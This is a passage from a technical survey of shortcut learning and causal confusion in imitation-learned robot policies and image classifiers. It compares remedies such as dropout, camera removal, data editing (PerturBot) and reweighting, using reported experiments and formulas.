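For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. For the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the maps, while masked images gave the highest AUC without improving the maps.

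Viviano and colleagues also built a simple task of counting crosses, with a planted nuisance in one corner. Saliency maps and accuracy mostly improved together, but the network trained on masked images counted well while its map still highlighted the nuisance. They suggest that filters learned inside the region also respond to similar patterns outside it. They warn that their datasets were small and the shifts large, and that a mask can't remove a nuisance inside the region. Their networks were also classifiers, so the experiment didn't include the distribution shift that a policy's own actions add.

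Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied game-playing networks trained by reward. They collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps and found that only three came with a further experiment. They then tested some claims of this kind by changing the state of the game. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. They reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The reward changed by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

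The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, which helps identify a likely nuisance, but it did not show which changes to the score would do harm. In Breakout, the maps had suggested that the network aimed at gaps in the wall of bricks. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the saliency did not reliably follow the gap. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

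More recent work also questions the reliability of saliency maps in general, but it shows that some methods can detect shortcuts. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used logic puzzles in which the necessary inputs are known. Every saliency method they analyzed sometimes missed some of those inputs. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that maps highlight whatever is visually prominent, whether or not it helps with the task. It questions a famous example in which a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that occurred with one class. It argues that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the watermark had not predicted the class. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds that most such studies inspect maps image by image, without a statistical test over the whole dataset.

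The favorable results come from methods that researchers tested on planted shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how predictions change when the image or the text changes. It flagged every case in which a classifier had followed a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut. It raised no false alarms, but each group had at most 15 inputs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) made a planted shortcut available to image classifiers at four rates. As the classifiers came to depend on the shortcut, their accuracy on images without it fell, and so did the importance that the paper's method assigned to the real features. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. None of the three versions of a rival method tracked this decline reliably on both datasets.

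## Dropout, camera removal and changed data compared on one robot policy

Most of the experiments described so far tested remedies against a single nuisance. Liu and colleagues measured several shortcuts in one robot policy after each remedy they tried, so readers can see whether a remedy for one shortcut affected another. They also compared limiting the policy's input with PerturBot, which instead changes the training data so that the shortcuts stop working.

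Liu and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They started from the pretrained model that *π0.5* (2025) introduced, in which a smaller network called the "action expert" generates the movements. They trained this model further by behavioral cloning on a two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist and a third overhead.

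### Three shortcuts from successful demonstrations

They describe three shortcuts, each of which arises because successful demonstrations resemble one another:

- In salience capture, the policy reaches for whatever is near the wrist camera. The target usually fills that camera's view in the demonstrations, because the operator is reaching for it.
- In noun lock-in, the policy ties an object's name to one action. If the robot has only ever picked up the bowl, it may grasp the bowl when told to push it.
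- In motor inertia, the policy lifts after closing the gripper, even if the gripper has closed on nothing.

Let $d$ be a decision, $s$ the shortcut cue and $e$ the evidence that ought to settle the decision. What the evidence adds once the policy has the cue is

$$I(d;e \mid s) = I(d;e) - \text{redundancy}$$

where the redundancy is the information about the decision that the cue duplicates. Suppose the instruction names one of two objects equally often, which gives 1 bit about what to grasp. If the named object always fills the wrist view, the view carries the same bit and the instruction adds nothing. If the other object fills the view in a quarter of the frames, the view carries only 0.19 bits, and the instruction adds the remaining 0.81.

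Motor inertia has a different cause. In successful demonstrations, a lift always follows a closed gripper, so the decision to lift has zero entropy and no evidence can provide information about it. Editing the images can't change that, so the training data must include recordings in which something else happens after the gripper closes.

### Noise, dropout and a missing camera

The robot's task was to put a named object into a named container. Each scene had six objects and three containers drawn from a pool of 100 items. Liu and colleagues trained on 500 demonstrations and tested every policy once on the same 50 layouts. They also ran 50 trials with a real distractor near the wrist camera but off the path to the target, and another 50 in which a scripted grasp closed on nothing.

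| Training | Task success | Reaches for the distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Noise, cropping and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| Wrist cameras removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Negative guidance | 46% | 48% | 62% |

With noise and dropout, the policy succeeded in one more layout and reached for the distractor in four fewer trials. The margins of error are between 9 and 14 points, so neither change is a detectable effect. The noise and dropout corrupted images generically, and Liu and colleagues did not test dropout that hides whole objects, as OREO does. Negative guidance, which corrects the policy's output while the policy runs, lowered both failure rates by 20 points but hardly changed task success.

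Removing the wrist cameras nearly eliminated reaches for the wrong object, but this could mean either that the policy chose the right object or that it couldn't see the distractor. Liu and colleagues therefore paired each probe with a change that should alter the action. They told the policy to pick up the object it should otherwise have ignored, and they compared empty grasps with secure ones.

| Training | Selects the object when told to | Reaches for it when not told to | Lifts a secured object | Lifts after an empty grasp |
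|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 88% | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Wrist cameras removed | 48% | 12% | 90% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 90% | 20% | 92% | 24% |

Without the wrist cameras, the policy found the object in fewer than half of the trials in which it was the target. Naming the object raised the selection rate by 36 points, compared with 20 under plain cloning, so the instruction mattered somewhat more. But with PerturBot, naming the object raised the rate by 70 points, and the policy was as good as the cloned policy at finding the object.

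Lifts after an empty grasp rose from 82% to 88% when the cameras were removed. The difference is three trials out of 50, well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the policy shifted to relying on the gripper's closing. Even a larger rise would be ambiguous, because the wrist cameras also best show whether the gripper is holding anything.

The fall in task success from 42% to 26% is not conclusive by itself either, but other studies have found similar drops. In *FoveaVLA*, Chen, Zha and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with only two outside cameras, and success fell from 52.1% to 25.0%. In *TAVIS* (2026), removing the wrist cameras lowered success from 47.1% to 27.5%. Chen and colleagues then gave the policy depth readings and enlarged crops from one outside camera, which raised success to 70.8%. On tasks with distractors, success reached 58.3%, compared with 25.0%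 for the policy with a wrist camera, though each of these two figures comes from only 12 trials. A policy can apparently get close-up detail without a camera that moves with the hand.

Restricting information inside the network also helped only partly in another test of this base model. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object and found that the arm usually went to where that object had been in training. The instruction influences the action both directly and through the image representation. Blocking the direct route raised correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200, and blocking the visual route lowered them to zero. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials when it had not moved. The direct route therefore contributed to the shortcut, but blocking it left most of the failures. Correct reaches on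 a larger test rose from 22.0% to 52.6% when the researchers also amplified the visual route.

### Decoys, captions and failed attempts

PerturBot makes three changes to the training data, each aimed at one shortcut:

- An image-editing model adds decoy objects to the wrist view, away from the path of the grasp. The recorded action stays correct, so the edited image can keep its label. Liu and colleagues reject any edit that hides the target or would require a different movement.
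- A vision-language model divides each recording into single actions and writes a detailed caption for each, covering the hand, the operation, the object and the place to grasp it. It uses a verb only if the recording contains that action.
- The researchers recorded 200 clips of random motion and 200 of failed attempts, cut them into segments and labeled each with what the arm actually did. A failed grasp might contribute a segment in which the empty gripper moves left and opens.

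The extra segments replace part of each training batch, so every policy trains for the same number of steps. The table covers every combination.

| Added to plain cloning | Task success | Reaches for the distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Decoys | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Captions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Extra segments | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| Decoys and captions | 64% | 30% | 76% |
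| Decoys and segments | 66% | 34% | 40% |
| Captions and segments | 68% | 58% | 38% |
| All three | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Decoys roughly halved the wrong reaches but barely affected the lifts, and the extra segments did the reverse. These effects are well outside the margins of error. The gains of 10 to 14 points in task success from single changes are not, since they amount to only five to seven layouts. All three changes together doubled task success from 42% to 84%, which is a clear gain.

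Liu and colleagues tested noun lock-in separately because placing objects in containers involves only one kind of operation. In simulation, they restored the starting scene of one task and gave the instruction for another task with the same object, such as moving a stapler instead of pressing it. Plain cloning performed the familiar action in 52% of 100 trials and the instructed one in 36%, compared with 19% and 71% for PerturBot. Leaving out the captions raised the rate of the familiar action to 43%, while leaving out either of the other changes raised it to at most 26%.

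Each change also adds variety to the training data, which might help whether or not the change addresses the shortcut. Liu and colleagues therefore ran controls that altered the same amount of data but left out the feature that was supposed to matter. Decoys placed anywhere in the wrist view, including in the gripper's path, reduced wrong reaches only to 50%, and task success was 40%. Some of those decoys made the recorded action wrong, because the arm would have hit them. Paraphrased instructions and longer captions without useful detail each gave 44% success. Replacing the added segments with extra successful demonstrations left the rate of lifting after an empty grasp at 80%, compared with 60% for random motion alone and 52% for failed attempts alone.

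The benefit of captions may depend on the task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on descriptions of each segment's movement. The robots then moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, with 50% expected by chance. But task success did not consistently improve.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra segments don't teach recovery, because they show the robot moving after an empty grasp but not returning to complete the original task. The policy may learn not to lift an empty gripper but still not learn to try again.

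### Twice as many demonstrations

People often collect more demonstrations when a policy is unreliable. Doubling them from 500 to 1,000 raised plain cloning's success rate from 42% to 48% but lowered the two failure rates by only 2 percentage points each. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison at four sizes, with three training runs at each.

| Demonstrations | Cloning, success | Cloning, wrong reaches | Cloning, empty lifts | PerturBot, success | PerturBot, wrong reaches | PerturBot, empty lifts |
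|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% | 66% | 28% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% | 96% | 14% | 18% |

PerturBot with 125 demonstrations matched plain cloning with 1,000. That comparison somewhat understates how much data PerturBot uses, because the count leaves out the recordings of random motion and failed attempts. Eight times as many ordinary demonstrations lowered cloning's wrong reaches by only 8 points, which is a more informative result than the match with PerturBot.

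A formula from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, helps to explain this. They consider a dataset made of two separately recorded parts that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dependence between task and viewpoint is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total entropy of the tasks and viewpoints within the two parts. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint identifies the task perfectly. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C$ is 8 bits and the dependence falls to 0.33. As in the traffic-light example, the number of recordings makes no difference if the mix stays the same.

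### Scoring edits that should and should not change the action

Because task success can rise while a shortcut remains, Liu and colleagues propose a second measure, GroundFscore, which needs no robot trials. It compares the policy's output before and after two kinds of edit. A null edit, such as a decoy or a paraphrase, should leave the action unchanged. A causal edit, such as naming another object, should change it by a known amount, which comes from two expert recordings that begin in the same state. For an observation $o$, an edit $e$ and the expert's action $a^*$,

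$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o) \rVert}{\lVert a^* \rVert}\right] \qquad S = \mathbb{E}_{\text{causal}}\left[\frac{\langle \pi(e(o)) - \pi(o),\, \Delta a^*_e \rangle}{\lVert \Delta a^*_e \rVert^2}\right]$$

$$\text{GroundFscore} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}$$

$R$ measures reliance on a nuisance, which is how much the policy responds when it should not. $S$ measures reliance on a cause, which is the share of the required change $\Delta a^*_e$ that the policy makes, ignoring movement at right angles to that change. Both are limited to the range from 0 to 1. The formula follows a score that *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) used for errors in image descriptions.

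Suppose the right action is a 10 cm movement. Adding a decoy should not change it, and shifting the target should add 4 cm. A policy that ignores its cameras changes its action by 0 cm in both cases, so $R$ and $S$ are both 0 and the score is 0, even though the decoy had no effect. A policy that drifts 5 cm because of the decoy and adds 3 of the 4 cm when the target shifts has an $R$ of 0.5 and an $S$ of 0.75, and it scores 0.6. If the drift falls to 1 cm, the score rises to 0.82.

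A test that uses only null edits, like the one in *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), would give a perfect score to the policy that ignores its cameras. The real policy scored 0.16 on visual edits without its wrist cameras, compared with 0.28 for plain cloning. It scored above zero, presumably because the overhead camera still showed some of the changes. Decoys raised the visual score to 0.51, captions raised the language score from 0.24 to 0.47, and the extra segments raised the motor score from 0.19 to 0.44.

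Liu and colleagues tested how well GroundFscore predicts failures on the robot, using 36 trained policies from twelve conditions. The rank correlation with avoiding failures on the shortcut probes was 0.72 for GroundFscore, 0.31 for task success, 0.44 for $1-R$ alone and 0.38 for $S$ alone. The difference between 0.72 and 0.31 has a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.68, so GroundFscore was probably a better predictor than task success, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

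The averages for the twelve conditions suggest a smaller advantage. If the failure rate is the plain average of wrong reaches and empty lifts, its rank correlation across conditions is about 0.72 with GroundFscore and 0.68 with task success. Much of GroundFscore's lead may therefore come from being less noisy than a success rate based on 50 layouts. The largest mismatch for both measures is the policy without wrist cameras, which has the lowest GroundFscore and task success but an average failure rate of 50%, compared with 75% for plain cloning. Not seeing the distractor lowers this policy's failure rate, so a perfect correlation with the failure rate would not be desirable.

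The same researchers designed the remedy, the probes and the score, and all three include distractors off the path to the target. They trained and scored the policy with different objects and used real objects in the probes, so it could not succeed by recognizing particular decoys or signs of image editing. Still, while the results show that PerturBot works against the kinds of nuisance it was built for, they provide little evidence about others, such as the color of the table or the position of the robot.

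All of these results also come from a single base model, and base models differ in how readily they learn shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained six base models on the same two simulated tasks, each recorded from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The model that Liu and colleagues used attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the instructed one in every trial, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. An adversarial remedy eliminated the shortcut in the four other models that had learned it. In the model Liu and colleagues used, the remedy failed in one of three training runs, and average success with the original viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%. Noise, camera removal or PerturBot could also have different effects on another base model.

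## Whether reliance was removed, reduced or moved

Liu and colleagues could tell what happened to each shortcut because they changed one feature at a time and recorded how the robot responded. Most other experiments report only scores, which can't show whether a remedy removed the reliance, reduced it or moved it to another nuisance.

### What each outcome would look like

If a remedy has removed the reliance, changing the nuisance alone leaves the policy's action the same. This must hold in the situations the policy creates as well as on the expert's frames. The action must also still respond to the cause, since a policy that always brakes would be unaffected by the nuisance too. If the remedy has only reduced the reliance, the action still changes, but less than before. To show that the reliance has moved, researchers must measure the policy's response to at least two nuisances before and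 after the remedy and find that one response fell while another rose.

How experimenters measure the response also matters. Alavi trained image classifiers on pictures with eight planted shortcuts and then changed one shortcut at a time. The other seven were usually enough to keep the predicted class the same, so a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured how far the classifier's scores moved found all eight. Counting changed actions may similarly miss reliance in a policy that can infer the last action from a command reading, a speed reading and past frames, so experimenters should record the probabilities of the policy's actions as well as the action it picks.

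The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that tests of remedies mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, and that removing a known shortcut can lead the model to rely on an unknown one.

| Remedy | What it restricts | Outside knowledge | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks over factors (de Haan and colleagues) | Learned factors of the image | Trials or expert queries | Removal, by inspecting the chosen masks in three tasks |
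| OREO | Kinds of object, at random in training | None | None, scores only |
| Information bottleneck (Bai and colleagues) | All information about the input | None | None, scores only |
| Adversary (Wen and colleagues) | Information about the previous action | A named nuisance | Removal, found in one task but not in a later test |
| Predicting the change in action (Chuang and colleagues) | The policy's access to past frames | A named nuisance | Reduction, found |
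| Past-motion dropout (ChauffeurNet) | The trail of past positions, in half of examples | A named nuisance | None |
| State dropout (PlanTF) | Speed, acceleration and steering readings, at random in training | Named nuisances | Reduction, found in one scene |
| Withheld command (Lee's drone) | The last command | A named nuisance | Moved reliance, found |
| Withheld hand position (Zhao, Lu and colleagues) | The robot's own readings | A named nuisance | Removal is certain for the readings, substitutes not tested |
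| GABRIL | Where the image network is active | Gaze | None, scores and activation maps only |
| Wrist cameras removed (Liu and colleagues) | Close-up views | A named source of nuisances | Reduction, found for one shortcut, with weaker use of the cause |
| PerturBot (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing, it changes the data | Named shortcuts | Reduction, found for three shortcuts |

Only the drone and two-armed robot experiments could have shown reliance moving between features. In the drone experiment, it moved. On the robot, decoys reduced wrong reaches without raising the rate of lifts after an empty grasp, so they did not noticeably shift reliance between those two shortcuts. OREO and the bottleneck are the only methods in the table that need no outside knowledge, and nobody measured how either one affects reliance.

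### Why demonstrations alone cannot settle the choice

There is a reason to doubt that a method without outside knowledge can reliably remove a nuisance. Suppose an engineer has recordings of a driver who always follows another car, and in every frame the traffic light is red exactly when the car ahead is braking. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The driver may be braking for the traffic light (world A) or for the car ahead (world B). Both worlds produce the same recordings.
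2. A policy that relies on the light and a policy that relies on the car ahead choose the same action in every frame. Their cloning losses are therefore equal, and more recordings of this kind keep them equal.
3. A regularizer adds a penalty $\Omega$ to the loss $L$, so training compares $L + \lambda\,\Omega(\pi_{\text{light}})$ with $L + \lambda\,\Omega(\pi_{\text{car}})$. Because $L$ is the same in both, the policy with the smaller penalty wins.
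4. The penalty depends on the policy and the recordings, which are the same in both worlds. Training therefore produces the same policy in both.
5. When the light is red and no car ahead is braking, the right action is to brake in world A and to drive on in world B. A policy that is right in one world is wrong in the other.

Randomness in training doesn't help. If training produces the light policy with probability $p$, it produces the correct policy with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B, an average of one half across the two worlds.

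This rules out a guarantee, but a regularizer can still be useful. If causes tend to be larger on the screen than nuisances, or simpler to encode, a preference for large or simple features will usually favor causes. Whether this condition holds depends on the tasks, and applying the regularizer doesn't test it.

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) proves a version of this argument for networks that predict sound from video. In its setting, an event determines the sound, and an object's appearance only accompanies the event. If appearance identifies the event perfectly in training, a predictor based on appearance has the same training error as one based on the event. Both features then have the same entropy, so an information bottleneck doesn't favor the event either. The paper adds that a bottleneck may still succeed, but it can't exclude the shortcut.

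### What breaks the tie

A small amount of disagreement between the features can be enough. Xu and colleagues varied how often appearance was tied to the event during training, and made it random in the rest of the examples. They then tested the networks on examples where the two were unrelated. The table gives the squared error on this test.

| Share of training examples with appearance tied to the event | Ordinary network | With a bottleneck | Trained to ignore changes in appearance |
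|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |
| 95% | 0.0026 | 0.0049 | 0.0021 |
| 100% | 0.1816 | 0.1637 | 0.0020 |

The ordinary network's error was one seventieth as large when 5% of examples were left random as when none were. But the event was fully recoverable from these inputs, so a network that had learned to use it gained nothing from also using appearance. In many policies' inputs, the cause is less clear than the nuisance, and then the examples where the two disagree favor the nuisance.

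Alavi's linear model gives the exact condition. If the features err independently of each other, logistic regression weighs each one by the log-odds of its agreement with the label. With a cause that agrees in a fraction $p$ of examples and nuisances that agree in fractions $\rho_j$, the model is right when every nuisance misleads only if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} > \sum_j \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

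When a cause that agrees 99% of the time conflicts with a nuisance that agrees 95% of the time, the model gives the right action a probability of 84%. If the two rates are swapped, the probability is 16%. When agreement is imperfect, the model therefore favors the better predictor, which in the copycat problem is usually the previous action.

Several weak nuisances can together outweigh a strong cause. Suppose the cause agrees with the right action in 98% of examples and two nuisances each agree in 90%. The cause contributes log-odds of 3.89 and the nuisances together contribute 4.39, so when both nuisances mislead, the model fails, giving the right action a probability of only 38%. Removing one nuisance raises this to 84%. A remedy can therefore correct the policy's behavior without removing its reliance on every nuisance, provided the cause outweighs the influence that remains.

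Outside knowledge differs by supplying a fact that is true in only one of the two worlds. For example, an engineer may know that this driver obeys traffic lights. Gaze data can help if the driver looks at the light and seldom at the car ahead. Trials help only if the policy encounters a red light with no braking car ahead.

A causal diagram can also show which inputs to leave out. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* tests this on a simulated four-legged robot that must walk through a maze in changing wind. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the policy has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations but misleads the policy when the wind changes. The diagram shows that the compass should be left out. Methods that did not use the diagram almost never reached the goal, while cloning on the inputs the diagram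 permits reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze.

The right inputs were not always enough to match the expert, though. In a larger maze the same cloning method reached 71% of the expert's success rate, and with a humanoid robot on a still longer task it reached 31%. The paper attributes the shortfall to compounding error.

### What the printed number still costs

Confounded Atari can indirectly test whether reliance on the printed action was removed. A policy that no longer relies on it should score about the same with and without it, so the gap in scores between the two versions of the games estimates how much the printed action still hurts performance. The averages below come from the 27 games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*.

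| Policy | Original games | Confounded games | Cost of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 82.0% | 73.2% | 8.8 points |
| OREO | 114.9% | 105.6% | 9.3 points |
| OREO's gain | 32.9 points | 32.4 points | |

OREO gained almost exactly as much over plain cloning without the planted number as with it. If it had removed the reliance on the number and kept its other advantages, it would have scored about 115% on both versions and gained nearly 42 points on the confounded one. Boxing inflates these averages, but the gains are still nearly equal without it, at 17.6 and 17.5 points. The number lowered OREO's score in 18 games and raised it in nine. It lowered plain cloning's score in 18 and raised it in eight, with one tie. OREO lost a slightly smaller share of its score than cloning did (8% against 11%), which is the only hint in these averages that it reduced the reliance.

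The results are clearer on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' recordings of human play because the number lowered scores more there. In Qbert, cloning's score fell from 8,646 to 3,597, OREO's from 10,085 to 4,508 and GABRIL's from 9,306 to 5,840. Qbert is an unusually bad case, so the table also gives the average and median loss over all 15 games.

| Policy | Loss in Qbert | Mean loss | Median loss | Games with a smaller loss than cloning |
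|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 58% | 30% | 26% | – |
| OREO | 55% | 31% | 34% | 8 of 15 |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 46% | 25% | 22% | 11 of 15 |
| GABRIL | 37% | 22% | 18% | 13 of 15 |

Adding the number lowered OREO's score as much as it lowered plain cloning's. GABRIL lost about a quarter less on average, and lost less in 13 of the 15 games, so it probably reduced the reliance but came far from removing it. These losses are only a proxy for reliance, because the same change in the policy's actions loses more points in some games than in others. They also depend heavily on the recordings. In Park and colleagues' experiments, adding the number raised OREO's score in Qbert from 5,763 to 6,966.

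Park and colleagues have a reply to this calculation. Ordinary games also contain nuisances, such as the scoreboard in Pong, and OREO may reduce reliance on those in both versions. If so, one would expect an equal gain. They take OREO's lead on the original games as a sign that it deals with naturally occurring causal confusion.

The Pong results give the reply some support. On the ordinary game, plain cloning scored 3.7, OREO scored 12.5, and the policy that never saw a scoreboard scored 15.9, so OREO recovered about 70% of the score apparently lost to the scoreboard. But DropBlock scored 11.6 and ordinary dropout 10.0, so most of that recovery didn't require grouping the screen into objects. A method that simply generalizes better would also be expected to produce an equal gain. It is also hard to see why a method that works on natural nuisances should do so little about a planted one,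 unless the planted number is too small to get its own codes.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The best-known evidence that remedies move reliance comes from image classification. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds. The classifier must label each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each image also contains two nuisances, the background (an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (a fire hydrant or a cow). Each nuisance matches the car's type in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% and neither in 0.25%.

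They reported how far accuracy fell below its usual level when one or both nuisances were misleading. The table converts some of these drops into accuracies.

| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Reweighted using background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Balanced using object labels | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
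| CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Li and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for a single nuisance, running each once with background labels and once with object labels. In all eight cases, the classifier got worse on images where only the unlabeled nuisance was misleading. They conclude that mitigating one shortcut amplifies the other.

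Their numbers also fit Alavi's explanation, in which the remedy removes accidental support but leaves reliance on the other nuisance unchanged. That explanation predicts better accuracy when both nuisances mislead, and accuracy on those images rose in all eight cases. The most dramatic example is training balanced by object labels, where accuracy with only the background misleading fell from about 82% to 32.9%. A classifier that ignores the object should do equally well when the object misleads too, and accuracy in that case was close, at 30.7%. Ordinary training had already scored only 28.4% when both misled, so the classifier need not have come to rely more on the background.

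CutMix lowered accuracy when the background was misleading, and lowered it more when the object was misleading too. Lost support from the object can't explain the larger drop, because the object no longer favored the correct answer. The classifier must have relied more on the background or less on the car. CutMix doesn't use any knowledge of the nuisances, so this result is a warning about methods that alter parts of an image at random. Cutout, which is closer to dropout, changed the results very little.

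Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But it raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points, and by 36 points for a network trained on images with altered textures. The class has 50 test images, so the difference is three images, and many of the other increases they report on ImageNet are similarly small.

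Last Layer Ensemble, the paper's own method, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and learns which layer to use for a given image. It nearly closed all three gaps on UrbanCars, but the designer has to know both nuisances and how to alter them.

Alavi later repeated the experiment on bird photographs, with the background and a watermark as nuisances. Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training with random watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. Yet accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks and 98.2% with both. Protection against known nuisances did not extend to the rest in a test with eight planted shortcuts, where neutralizing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images in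 which only the other four were misleading.

### How far this carries over to policies

Unlike a cloned policy, these classifiers don't influence the images they receive next, and their two nuisances were independent given the label. A cloned policy's nuisances are often near copies of one another, because the last command, the measured speed and the past frames all reveal the expert's previous action.

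That difference makes a real shift more likely. In Alavi's model, removing one nuisance leaves the weight on an independent one unchanged. Suppose instead that a policy receives the same nuisance through two inputs and that training gives the nuisance a total weight of 4.6. A penalty on squared weights splits this into 2.3 for each input. If the designer withholds one input, training puts the whole 4.6 on the other, and the policy relies on the nuisance as much as before.

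Lee's drone behaved similarly. Its response to a swapped velocity reading more than tripled after Lee withheld the last command. The comparison uses single training runs with different amounts of data, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance. Lost support can't explain it either, because Lee measured the response directly. The drone is therefore stronger evidence than UrbanCars that reliance can move in policies, though it is one policy on one task.

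### Four views of the remedy

Park and colleagues argue that regularization is good enough in practice, and OREO raised scores in most games without trials or a causal model. Alavi's condition supports this view more than its critics usually admit, since a policy can act correctly once the cause outweighs the remaining nuisances. But a designer can't know whether a policy has reached that point without measuring its reliance on those nuisances, and OREO's lower scores with the printed number suggest that its policies often did not reach it.

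De Haan and colleagues hold that choosing the right features requires trials or an expert. The identifiability argument supports this when the cause and the nuisance feature always agree in the demonstrations. But trials can't help if the two features also agree throughout the trials.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues blame the feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs. They sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the table, $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert did. The last column uses $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $C = 40$.

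| Regime | Condition | Remedy | Bound on mistakes with plain cloning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The network can represent the expert's rule exactly | More data and a flexible network | Approaches 0 | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | It can't, but the expert visits every state the policy will reach | Recorded demonstrations and a simulator | $CT\varepsilon$ | 4 |
| Hard | It can't, and the expert never visits some of those states | An expert who answers questions during training | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 10 |

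For the middle regime, the proposed method runs the policy in a simulator, estimates how much more often the policy visits each state than the expert did, and weights the recorded frames accordingly. If the estimates are good, the bound falls to about $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 mistakes in the example.

The traffic-light recording shows why reweighting can work without any causal knowledge. Frames that combine a green light with a previous action of braking make up 1% of the recording but 40% of the copier's own run. Giving those frames 40 times their weight, and dropping the frames the copier never reaches, raises the copier's training error from 1% to 40%. Training would then favor the policy that reads the light. If the recording contained no such frames, the copier would agree with it perfectly. No weighting could help then, for the same reason a regularizer fails, and the problem would belong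 to the hard regime.

Spencer and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks are too easy to reveal the problem. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 in MountainCar against −99.6. They repeated experiments in which others had found cloning weak, including some by de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. Poor training may therefore have caused some of the failures blamed on causal confusion. Such easy benchmarks also made it hard to show how much their own correction helps.

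Their account fits the copycat problem better than it fits some other nuisances. In the bookshelf task, the background misled the robot even though the robot had done nothing to change it. A simulator would expose that shortcut only if someone had thought to vary the background. They grant one exception, the robot in the wind, where an unobserved influence causes failures that unlimited data can't fix.

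Liu and colleagues change the data to break the correlation that the shortcut relies on. This method produced the largest measured drop in reliance on more than one shortcut in the same policy, but it depends on someone listing the shortcuts. Xu and colleagues prove that if several nuisances each match the event perfectly and training neutralizes only some of them, the predictor may still use information from the others.

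Edited data can also mislead a policy. Alavi randomized the backgrounds of bird photographs, then let 5% of the edits swap in a bird of the other class while keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% because the bad edits trained the network to rely less on the bird, while the watermark still matched the label. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with carelessly placed decoys.
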